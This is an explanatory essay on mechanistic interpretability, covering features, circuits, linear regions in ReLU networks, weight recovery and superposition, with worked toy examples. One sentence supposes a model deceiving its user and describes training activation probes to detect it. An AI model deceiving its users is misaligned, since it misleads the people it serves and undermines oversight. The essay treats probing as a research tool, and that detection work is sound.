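# Can Deep Non-linear Neural Networks Be Disentangled into a Form Humans Understand?

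## What does it mean to understand a neural network from the inside?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest Go programs all run on neural networks. People write the code that sets up the network and trains it, but the training process sets the numbers the network multiplies by. It adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the right ones. A programmer can therefore build a network that recognises dogs without knowing how it does so.

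*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers in the field try to find out whether people can take a trained deep network apart into pieces that they understand and that together account for what the network computes. If this is possible only in part, they also need to find out how large that part is and how much the rest matters.

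### One input through a small network

Take a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a picture of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right 0.2.

Both numbers go to two hidden units, A and B, which sit between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, a number set during training that determines how strongly one unit influences another, and adds up the results. Unit A has a weight of 1 on the left pixel and −1 on the right, so its sum is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Unit B has the same weights swapped, so its sum is −0.7. Each sum then passes through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so A becomes 0.7 and B becomes 0. The output unit adds these two values, each with a weight of 1, to give the network's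 answer, 0.7.

The values that units take as the network processes a picture are called activations. They change from picture to picture, while the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is a hidden unit taken after its ReLU, a layer is a group of units that work side by side, and the network's parameters are all its weights together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image networks that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes the earlier neuron as exciting the later one when the weight between them is positive and inhibiting it when the weight is negative. Real networks usually also add a constant to each sum, called the bias, which behaves like a weight on an input that always equals 1.

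Written compactly, the weights between two layers form a matrix, a table with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. With *x* for the pixels, *h* for the hidden neurons and *y* for the output, the whole network is

*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x*),  *y* = *W*₂*h*

where *W*₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and *W*₂ is (1, 1). A deep network repeats the first of these operations through many layers, with thousands of units in each.

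ReLU is the non-linearity in this network. Without it, the output would be zero for every picture, because the two sums always cancel when added. With ReLU, the network measures contrast, which is how much the two pixels differ, whichever is brighter. But it no longer follows the rule that the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. Swapping the two pixels still gives an output of 0.7. If we add the original and swapped pictures pixel by pixel, both pixels come to 1.1 (brighter than white, but the arithmetic still works). The rule predicts an output of 1.4, but the network gives 0 because the two pixels are equal.

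### The transformer in outline

Most of the networks that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but which every layer reads from and adds its result to. The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. Its several attention heads work in parallel, and each computes how much to draw on each available token, then copies information from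 those tokens' streams into the current one. The MLP layer works on each token separately. Like the two-pixel network, it consists of a matrix, a non-linearity and another matrix, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by a transformer's neurons. After the last pair, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, it is

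stream = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + …

with one bracket for each pair of layers so far. This is a gift to anyone who wants to take the network apart, because each layer's contribution appears as a separate term. The terms are less independent than they look, though, since each layer computes its own from everything that earlier layers have added. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 such pairs.

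### Having the numbers and making sense of them

Anyone who has a neural network's weights has far more access to it than neuroscientists have to a brain. They can look at each weight, record every activation on any input they like, and change a single weight and run the network again. The developers of an open model publish its weights, so anyone with enough storage can download and study them. The developers of a closed model can study its weights in private.

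Access to a network's code and weights does little to explain how it works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. The weights and the elementary operations completely describe what the network does, but Lillicrap and Kording knew no one who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

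Lillicrap and Kording argue that a description has to be compact for a person to use it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games. A table of the right move for every position in all of them would be complete, but nobody would learn the game from it, whereas three short rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Lillicrap and Kording also suggest a demanding test for networks. If people had a suitable language for describing how a trained network works, they could use it to write a capable network directly, without training it.

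Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns readable source code into a long string of machine instructions. Someone who has only the instructions can see every one of them and still have no idea what the program is for, but with patience may work back to something like the source. The comparison is good up to a point, but a trained network never had source code written by a person with reasons for each line, so there may be no tidy original to recover.

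### Features and circuits

To describe a network usefully, researchers need units larger than a single weight and smaller than the whole network. They most often use features and circuits.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a sentence. In the two-pixel network, "the left pixel is brighter" is a feature, and neuron A carries it. Often, though, no single neuron carries a feature. If a layer has *n* neurons, their activations on a given input mark a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. In the two-pixel network, contrast regardless of side is the direction that mixes A and B equally. Directions became important to the field because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Many researchers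 attribute this to superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons.

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a feature: the pattern in the activations must predict whether the property is present, and changing the pattern must change the network's behaviour in the corresponding way. The property does not need a name in any human language, so the definition allows for a network that relies on distinctions nobody has thought to draw.

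The word "feature" causes some confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use it to mean a property of the input, while others mean the part of the network that represents that property. Philosophers have long distinguished these as the content of a representation and its vehicle. For example, we can ask whether a language model represents its user's age (content) and whether it does so with one neuron or with a direction spread over a thousand (vehicle). Evidence on one question may not help answer the other.

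A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. For Olah and colleagues, the parts are features and the connections are the weights between them. In the example, the circuit that handles pictures with a brighter left pixel consists of both pixels, neuron A, the output unit and the three weights that join them. In work on transformers, a part can be much larger, such as a whole attention head or MLP layer. Two circuits for the same behaviour can therefore differ simply because researchers divided the network into parts of different sizes.

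### Decomposing, describing, validating

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, divides reverse-engineering into three steps. The steps are the same for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network.

The first step is decomposition, which means breaking the network into simpler parts. The obvious parts are the ones its designers named, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that these do not correspond well to the jobs the network performs. If we divide the two-pixel network by pixel, we can correctly say that brightening the left pixel raises the output in some pictures and lowers it in others, but this explains little. Dividing the network by neuron is more helpful because each neuron has one clear job. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional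 Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the general point that with badly chosen parts, researchers can describe every part correctly and still not explain the whole.

Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to assume that a network has one right decomposition, as Sharkey and colleagues seem to when they write of carving it "at its joints". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without regarding any of these as the true level. For Williams and colleagues, a good decomposition serves the purpose at hand, so someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from someone who wants to know how it generalises.

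Description means forming a hypothesis about what each part does. A researcher can study what activates a part, typically by collecting the inputs on which it is most active, or what effect it has, typically by ablation (removing the part or replacing its value with a neutral one). Sharkey and colleagues recommend doing both. Neuron A is most active when the left pixel is white and the right one is black. Fixing it at zero makes the output drop to zero for every picture whose left pixel is brighter than the right, and leaves the output unchanged for all others. In a large network the pattern is seldom so clear, and people who look through examples tend to find a concept they already had.

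That is why the last step is validation. A description should predict things its author has not yet observed, such as how active the part will be on new inputs or what ablating it will change downstream. A stricter test is to replace the part with one built by hand from the description. Researchers can also test their methods on a network they already understand because they set its weights themselves. If a description fails, they have to revise it or the decomposition it is based on. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has often skipped validation and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

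An explanation can match the network's outputs and still fail the test. Suppose someone says that the two-pixel network finds the brighter pixel, finds the darker one and subtracts the darker value from the brighter. This gives the right output for every possible picture, but it misdescribes the network, which has no unit that holds the brighter pixel's value. It also can't be used to predict what happens when someone ablates neuron A. The explanation lacks faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs, beyond matching its output. Gauderis and colleagues add that faithfulness comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of inputs.

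### How much understanding is enough?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Either ability is enough, so the definition covers both someone who could predict a model's response to any input and someone who knew only enough to repair one fault.

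The most ambitious kind of understanding is a complete account of the whole network. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) aims to fully understand how neural networks work, but admits that nobody has a watertight definition of "fully". The word is easy to define for the two-pixel network, which has only six weights, each with a reason given in the description above. It is much harder to define for a network with billions of weights. A reader who commented on Gao's essay considered several meanings. One is that a single person must hold all the detail in mind, which is out of reach because the world is very detailed and AI systems take on much of that detail. Perhaps, then, a person need only be able to answer any given question after long enough study.

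A more limited goal is to explain one behaviour, such as how a language model predicts which of two names comes next in a sentence. Barez and colleagues describe two versions of this goal. Some researchers define the behaviour by a set of prompts and look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's performance on them. Others trace how the model arrived at its answer to a single prompt. Either kind of explanation can be good and still leave nearly all of the network unexplained. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, most current research deals with fragments of this kind.

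A still more limited goal is to answer one question about the network reliably, such as whether the model is deceiving its user in this conversation. Researchers often start from the concept, which takes less effort than reverse-engineering the network. They collect examples with and without deception and train a probe, a small classifier trained to tell the two apart from the network's activations. But a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, and its success shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

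Narrowing the goal to a single question does not always make it easier, because a certain answer can require checking the whole network. For example, the overall brightness of the picture does not affect the two-pixel network, because the weights into each neuron add up to zero, so any brightness added equally to both pixels cancels out. We can be certain of this only because we can see all six weights. Gao's commenter made the same point about large models, arguing that to be sure of the answer to even one question, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that overturns it. In practice, then, a "reliable" answer about a large model has to mean one with strong evidence behind it, and people disagree about how strong that evidence must be.

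Much of the disagreement about whether anyone understands neural networks comes from these differences. A researcher who says that nobody does may mean the complete account, while a colleague who objects may mean a well-tested circuit for one behaviour, and they can both be right. The same ambiguity affects the field's debate about priorities. Researchers who favour ambitious interpretability aim for the complete account, while those who favour pragmatic interpretability use partial understanding and judge it by success on concrete tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose the pragmatic approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

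## Why is one linear layer easy to read from its weights and a stack of non-linear layers hard?

Suppose a model takes two numbers and computes

*y* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂

Raising *x*₁ by 1 raises the output by 3, and raising *x*₂ by 1 lowers it by 2. This is true at every input, so someone who knows the two weights knows everything the model can do. A linear layer with many outputs has one such formula per output, and each row of its matrix holds the weights of one formula. Deep networks are hard to read largely because the effect of changing one number can depend on the rest of the input and on the number's starting value, so the same change can raise the output at one input and lower it at another.

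### Linear layers collapse into one matrix

Depth alone does not cause the trouble. Take a model with two hidden units and no non-linearity:

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂,  *h*₂ = *x*₁ − 4*x*₂,  *y* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂

If we substitute the hidden units into the last formula, we get *y* = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₁ − 4*x*₂, which is 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ again. In general, applying *W*₁ and then *W*₂ is the same as applying the single matrix *W*₂*W*₁, so a hundred linear layers multiply out into one. The biases combine into one constant for each output. Infinitely many pairs of layers multiply out to the weights 3 and −2, and they all compute the same function, so there is little point in asking what the hidden units of a linear stack mean.

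A single matrix can still be too big to take in. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs it has a million entries, each of them easy to interpret. Singular value decomposition is a standard way of organising them. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how much of one pattern is present in the input, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength, and adds the result to the output in the form of another pattern. For example, the layer

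*y*₁ = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂,  *y*₂ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂

splits into two parts. One adds 1.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂) to both outputs. The other adds 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) to *y*₁ and takes the same amount away from *y*₂. If the inputs are two pixels, this layer triples their overall brightness and leaves the difference between them as it was, which is easier to grasp than four separate weights. The parts run from the strongest to the weakest, and keeping only the first few gives the closest approximation to the matrix that so few parts allow. The method requires the patterns to be perpendicular to one another, however, and nothing guarantees that patterns chosen in this way match any concept a person has.

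### Where even a linear layer misleads

The weights of a linear layer are only as meaningful as its inputs. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a logistic regression (one linear layer, followed by a function that turns its score into a probability) to tell ankle boots from bags in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. It classified 99.7% of new pictures correctly. A person would learn little from a single weight, such as the one on pixel 437, but when the researchers drew all 784 weights as a picture, the ankle and heel of the boot stood out. The picture is readable because people are good at seeing shapes, and most kinds of input can't be displayed as conveniently.

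Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ is its floor area and *x*₂ its number of rooms, in suitable units, and the two nearly always rise together in the data. Houses with more rooms then get higher predictions, although the weight on rooms is negative. That weight describes what would happen if the number of rooms rose and the floor area stayed the same, which hardly ever happens in the data. If the two inputs were equal for every house in the data, 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, 103*x*₁ − 102*x*₂ and *x*₁ alone would all fit equally well. The weights still describe the model exactly, but they are a poor guide to how house prices depend on floor area and rooms, and to which input "matters" for the houses the model will actually see.

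### What a non-linearity changes

Now add two ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). On these inputs, it computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. No linear model can do this. It would need a bias of 0 to output 0 at (0, 0), and both weights would then have to be 1 to output 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With those values, it would output 2 at (1, 1).

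The network's behaviour depends on which of its two neurons are active, meaning above zero:

| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Active neurons | Formula for *y* | Effect of raising *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | none |
| between 0 and 1 | the first | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | raises *y* |
| above 1 | both | 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ | lowers *y* |

At (0.2, 0.2) the output is 0.4, and increasing *x*₁ by 0.1 raises the output to 0.5. At (1, 0.5) the output is 0.5, and the same increase in *x*₁ lowers it to 0.4. The weights are the same at both points, but the second neuron is active at only one of them, and whether it is active depends on both inputs together.

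So *x*₁ has no single effect on the output. Switching it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when *x*₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when *x*₂ is 1. Averaging doesn't help, because the average effect is zero even though the switch changes the output every time. Some non-linearities are easier to work with than ReLU. A bilinear layer, for example, multiplies two linear sums together, which keeps the algebra manageable. But they all make the effect of one input depend on the values of the others.

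This network is still easy to understand, because the table has only three rows. The harder question is how fast the table grows.

### Folding the input

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, answered it with a very small building block, often called the tent map. For *x* between 0 and 1, it is

*t*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − ½)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as *x* goes from ½ to 1. We can feed this output into a second copy of the same two neurons. As *x* goes from 0 to ½, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1, so its output rises and falls once. As *x* goes from ½ to 1, it receives the same values in reverse, so its output rises and falls again. The graph of *t*(*t*(*x*)) therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles both numbers, so ten copies in sequence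 use 20 neurons and give 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces.

This network has 60 weights and biases, with only five different values: 1, 2, −4, 0 and −½. A person could learn them all in a minute and still be unable to guess that an input of 0.3 gives 0.8 while 0.301 gives 0.224.

A network with one hidden layer needs far more neurons to produce the same graph. Each neuron can add only one kink, so 1,024 pieces take at least 1,023 neurons, a count that *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives in general form. Telgarsky explains that adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one function into the other can multiply those numbers. He also showed that the gap remains even if we allow some errors. On 2ᵏ evenly spaced points with alternating labels, a deep network whose size grows only in proportion to *k* can label every point correctly, but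 a shallow network mislabels at least a sixth of them unless its size grows exponentially with *k*.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a layer as folding its input. The layer can map several separate areas of its input onto the same output, so whatever the later layers do to that output applies to all of those areas. In the same way, cutting one shape out of a folded sheet of paper produces many copies of it.

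Folding matters for interpretability because it gives the tent network a short explanation: fold the interval in half, stretch it back to full length, and do this ten times. A function with a huge number of pieces can therefore be simple to explain, if someone finds the pattern behind them. We know the pattern here because Telgarsky designed it, and it is far from clear that trained networks contain patterns this simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the result does not show that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact deep solution if they did.

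### How many regions does a network have?

When ReLU is a network's only non-linearity, its input space divides into linear regions. Within a region no neuron switches on or off, and the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. The exclusive-or network has three regions, one for each row of the table. (Researchers do not fully agree on the term: Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that can give different counts for the same network.)

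Montúfar and colleagues worked out how large the number can get. Take a network with *n*₀ inputs and *L* hidden layers of *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*_L neurons, where no layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs. With the best choice of weights, the number of regions is at least

(⌊*n*₁/*n*₀⌋ × ⌊*n*₂/*n*₀⌋ × … × ⌊*n*_{L−1}/*n*₀⌋)^*n*₀ × [C(*n*_L, 0) + C(*n*_L, 1) + … + C(*n*_L, *n*₀)]

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The first bracket counts the folds made by every layer except the last, and the second counts the pieces into which the last layer can cut the folded space. For one input and ten layers of two neurons, the formula gives 2⁹ × 3 = 1,536. That is more than the tent network's 1,024 because the last layer can cut the interval into three pieces. If all 20 neurons are in a single layer, they can produce at most 21 pieces.

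These are maximums, reached with carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied what happens with ordinary weights. When they added a little random noise to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's construction, the number of pieces fell sharply. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights leaves every region in place, but the change has to be very small when the pieces are a thousandth of a unit wide.

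Hanin and Rolnick then proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however many layers they are spread over. In their experiments, the number of regions was about equal to the number of neurons, and stayed close to it while the networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with 95 to 98% accuracy. A neuron creates many regions only if it switches on and off many times along the line, which requires its input to swing back and forth across its threshold. Random weights seldom produce such swings, and training does not seem to produce them either.

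Later in 2019, Hanin and Rolnick extended the argument from lines to whole input spaces in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. A network with *N* neurons and *n*₀ inputs has, on average, roughly *N*^*n*₀ / *n*₀! regions, again regardless of depth. For one of their test networks, with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. By the bound of Montúfar and colleagues, the right weights could give the same network more than 34 million. When Hanin and Rolnick trained it to memorise random labels on random points, a task on which extra regions should be useful, the number of regions rose only by a small factor. In *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), Qi, Wei and colleagues counted regions in small trained networks and found that harder tasks of this kind can even reduce the number, sometimes to the point where the network fails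 to separate the classes at all.

So trained networks have far fewer regions than the worst case. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand them, but the numbers are small only because the networks have few inputs, and the number of inputs is an exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula. When a network of N neurons has more inputs than neurons, their bound becomes 2ᴺ, which is about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 neurons and a 784-pixel image. A typical network may use far fewer regions than that, but their theorem no longer guarantees it.

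### Reading the network exactly inside one region

Inside a single region, a ReLU network is as readable as *y* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂. Each neuron there is either on throughout or off throughout, so its ReLU does no more than multiply by a fixed number, 1 or 0. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are matrices that multiply each neuron in the two hidden layers by its 1 or 0, then a network without biases computes

*y* = *W*₃*D*₂*W*₂*D*₁*W*₁*x*

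for every input in the region. This is a stack of linear layers, so it collapses into one matrix. Chu and colleagues built a method called OpenBox on this fact. For any input, it records which neurons are on, multiplies out the matrices and returns the weights of the resulting linear formula. It also returns the boundaries of the region, because a full explanation of an answer has to include why the input falls under this formula and not under a neighbouring one.

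OpenBox's result is exact. Chu and colleagues compared it with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. On pictures of coats and pullovers, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's every time, while those of LIME's simple models were quite different. The networks they tested were tiny and used few formulas. One with 22 hidden neurons used 266 formulas on its training data, out of about four million conceivable on–off patterns. Another, with ten hidden neurons, used 78 to tell boots from bags.

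Even exact weights can be hard to interpret. In telling coats from pullovers, the network was right on 86.8% of new pictures and a logistic regression on 83.9%. Shown as an image, the logistic regression's weights had a recognisable collar and shoulders. Chu and colleagues call the image of the network's weights "cluttered", even within one region.

The larger difficulty is getting from understanding one region to understanding the whole network. Chu and colleagues write that interpreting single cases is "far from the understanding of the overall behavior" of a network, so they collect the formulas for all the regions, which together are mathematically equivalent to the network. This is reasonable for a network with 78 regions. For a large network, the list of formulas would be far longer than the list of weights it was supposed to explain, and most new inputs might well fall in regions nobody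 had examined. The list would resemble the complete table of tic-tac-toe moves that Lillicrap and Kording thought no one could learn from.

A list of regions also leaves out what the regions have in common. For the ten-fold tent map, the list would contain 1,024 formulas with slopes of 1,024 or −1,024, and it would not show the folding. Neighbouring regions usually differ in the state of one neuron, so their formulas share nearly all of their computation, but this is hard to see once the matrices are multiplied out. Explaining the whole network requires going back to the separate neurons or layers and describing what they contribute across many regions.

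Even listing the regions can be infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. With two or more hidden layers, just deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that can take the weights of any network and solve either problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be much easier.

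### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that someone who can only feed inputs to a ReLU network and look at its outputs can often work out its weights, despite the non-linearity. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a steady rate until some neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes. The method looks for these kinks. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, they form a flat surface whose equation gives the neuron's weights. In the exclusive-or network, the kinks lie along the lines *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, so we can tell that there are two neurons, that both give equal weight to the two inputs, and that their thresholds are 0 and 1.

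The surface for a neuron in a deeper layer bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier neuron, because the earlier neuron starts or stops contributing there. The sharpness of the bend shows how strongly the two neurons are connected. The method can in principle recover the whole network layer by layer, starting from the first. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and nearly all of the second layer in two-layer networks, with very high accuracy.

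The order of the neurons in a layer and their scale remain undetermined, because neither affects the output. The term 2 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) in the exclusive-or network is the same function as ReLU(2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 2), so the weights into that neuron could be 1 or 2, as long as the weight out of it makes up for the change. In a linear model a weight of 3 always means the same thing, but in a ReLU network we can't interpret the size of a single weight without knowing the weights on the other side of the neuron.

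Adding noise to the outputs defeats the method, and some weights have no effect that an outsider could detect. Later work has gone further, but according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), such attacks still target relatively small or simple ReLU networks that calculate at high precision.

For interpretability, though, these limits hardly matter. Suppose the method worked perfectly on GPT-3. Its user would then hold the matrices that OpenAI has held since 2020, and would be no closer to knowing what they do. (Theorems on non-linear unmixing concern a different kind of recovery, namely when the hidden causes of some data are recoverable from the data.)

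### Attention and normalisation

Transformers are even harder to read because the strength of the connections between tokens depends on the input. In an MLP layer, the weights are constant and the input determines only which neurons are on, but an attention layer computes the strength of each connection from the input. An attention head gives every available token a score, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get proportions that add up to 1. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the head takes 88% of its information from the first and 12% from the second. If the second token's score rises to 2, the split becomes 50–50, so the first token contributes much less even though its own score hasn't changed.

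When these proportions are held fixed, the information a head copies is a linear function of the tokens it reads from, which Elhage and colleagues used in their framework. But the proportions vary smoothly with the input, so an attention layer has no regions where a single linear formula is exactly right, and applying OpenBox's method gives only an approximation near one input. Many transformers also use smooth functions instead of ReLU in their MLP layers, with the same consequence. Depth can also add complexity. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) shows that the number of linear regions transformers can attain when approximating piecewise linear functions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

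The formula for the residual stream left out normalisation, the rescaling between layers. Before the stream enters a layer, the network divides every number in it by a measure of their overall size, which keeps the values in a range that training can handle. For example, ignoring a constant factor, a stream of two numbers, 3 and 4, has a length of 5 and reaches the next layer as 0.6 and 0.8. If an earlier layer had made the first number 0 instead of 3, the second would reach it as 1 instead of 0.8, even though it is 4 in both cases. Anything a layer adds to the stream therefore changes, at least slightly, how strongly later layers receive everything else in it.

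## Why would one neuron take part in several unrelated jobs?

A network would be easier to explain if each neuron had one job, as in the two-pixel network. Olah and colleagues found many such neurons in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, for instance, and others to dogs' heads. But one neuron, labelled 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

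The researchers checked whether these three things might share some property that people overlook. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element, so the neuron is polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector is easy to understand. But if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

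### Cars among the dogs

Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a circuit in the same network. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car neuron's output goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs, so difficulty telling the two apart cannot explain the mixing.

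They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can determine which is present from the whole pattern of activations. The superposition hypothesis extends this idea to networks in general, proposing that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A single circuit was weak evidence for such a general claim, and Olah and colleagues presented their claims as speculative.

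### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions are enough to show how the scheme works and when it fails. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, use an example with three features, each represented by a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

*w*₁ = (1, 0),  *w*₂ = (−½, 0.87),  *w*₃ = (−½, −0.87)

The network stores a set of features by adding up the directions of the active ones. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's direction, which means multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. The network then applies a ReLU to each readout.

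| Active features | Stored point | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the overlap between directions produces two false readouts of −½. This is called interference, and here the ReLU removes all of it, so two numbers can store three features without error. With two features active, each halves the other's readout. A more elaborate decoder could still identify the pair, because no single feature or other pair produces the same point. With all three active, the directions cancel and the stored point is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

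Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active (with value 1) with probability *p*, independently of the others. A network that avoids overlap can store two features perfectly and must always report the third as absent, which gives an average squared error of *p*. The triangle makes errors only when at least two features are active. Two active features give an error of ¼ + ¼, and three give an error of 3, so the average is

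½ × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

If each feature is active 1% of the time, the error is 0.01 without sharing and about 0.00015 with it. If each is active half the time, sharing is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. The errors are equal when *p*, the probability that a feature is active, is about 0.46. Sharing works better for rare features because it causes error only when features coincide, which happens roughly in proportion to *p*² when *p* is small, whereas dropping a feature causes error every time that feature occurs, with probability *p*.

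Many features of language occur far less than 1% of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses its own authors as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably make up far fewer than one in a million tokens of text.

### What a trained network chooses to store

The triangle is an arrangement made by hand. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce anything like it, so they built networks small enough to inspect completely and used artificial data whose features they had defined themselves. Each input *x* was a list of feature values. A feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then restore it:

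*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying *h* by the transposed matrix *W*ᵀ gives the dot product of *h* with every direction, as in the triangle. The term *b* is a list of biases. Training minimised the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with each feature's error multiplied by a number called its importance.

For comparison, the researchers trained a version without the ReLU. It never stored more features than *h* had dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, it stored only the five most important, however sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were always active. As the researchers made the features sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important kept their own dimensions longest.

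To see where these changes happen, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from one tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often both were active from always to 1% of the time. The networks left out the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and matched a calculation of which arrangement gives the lowest error.

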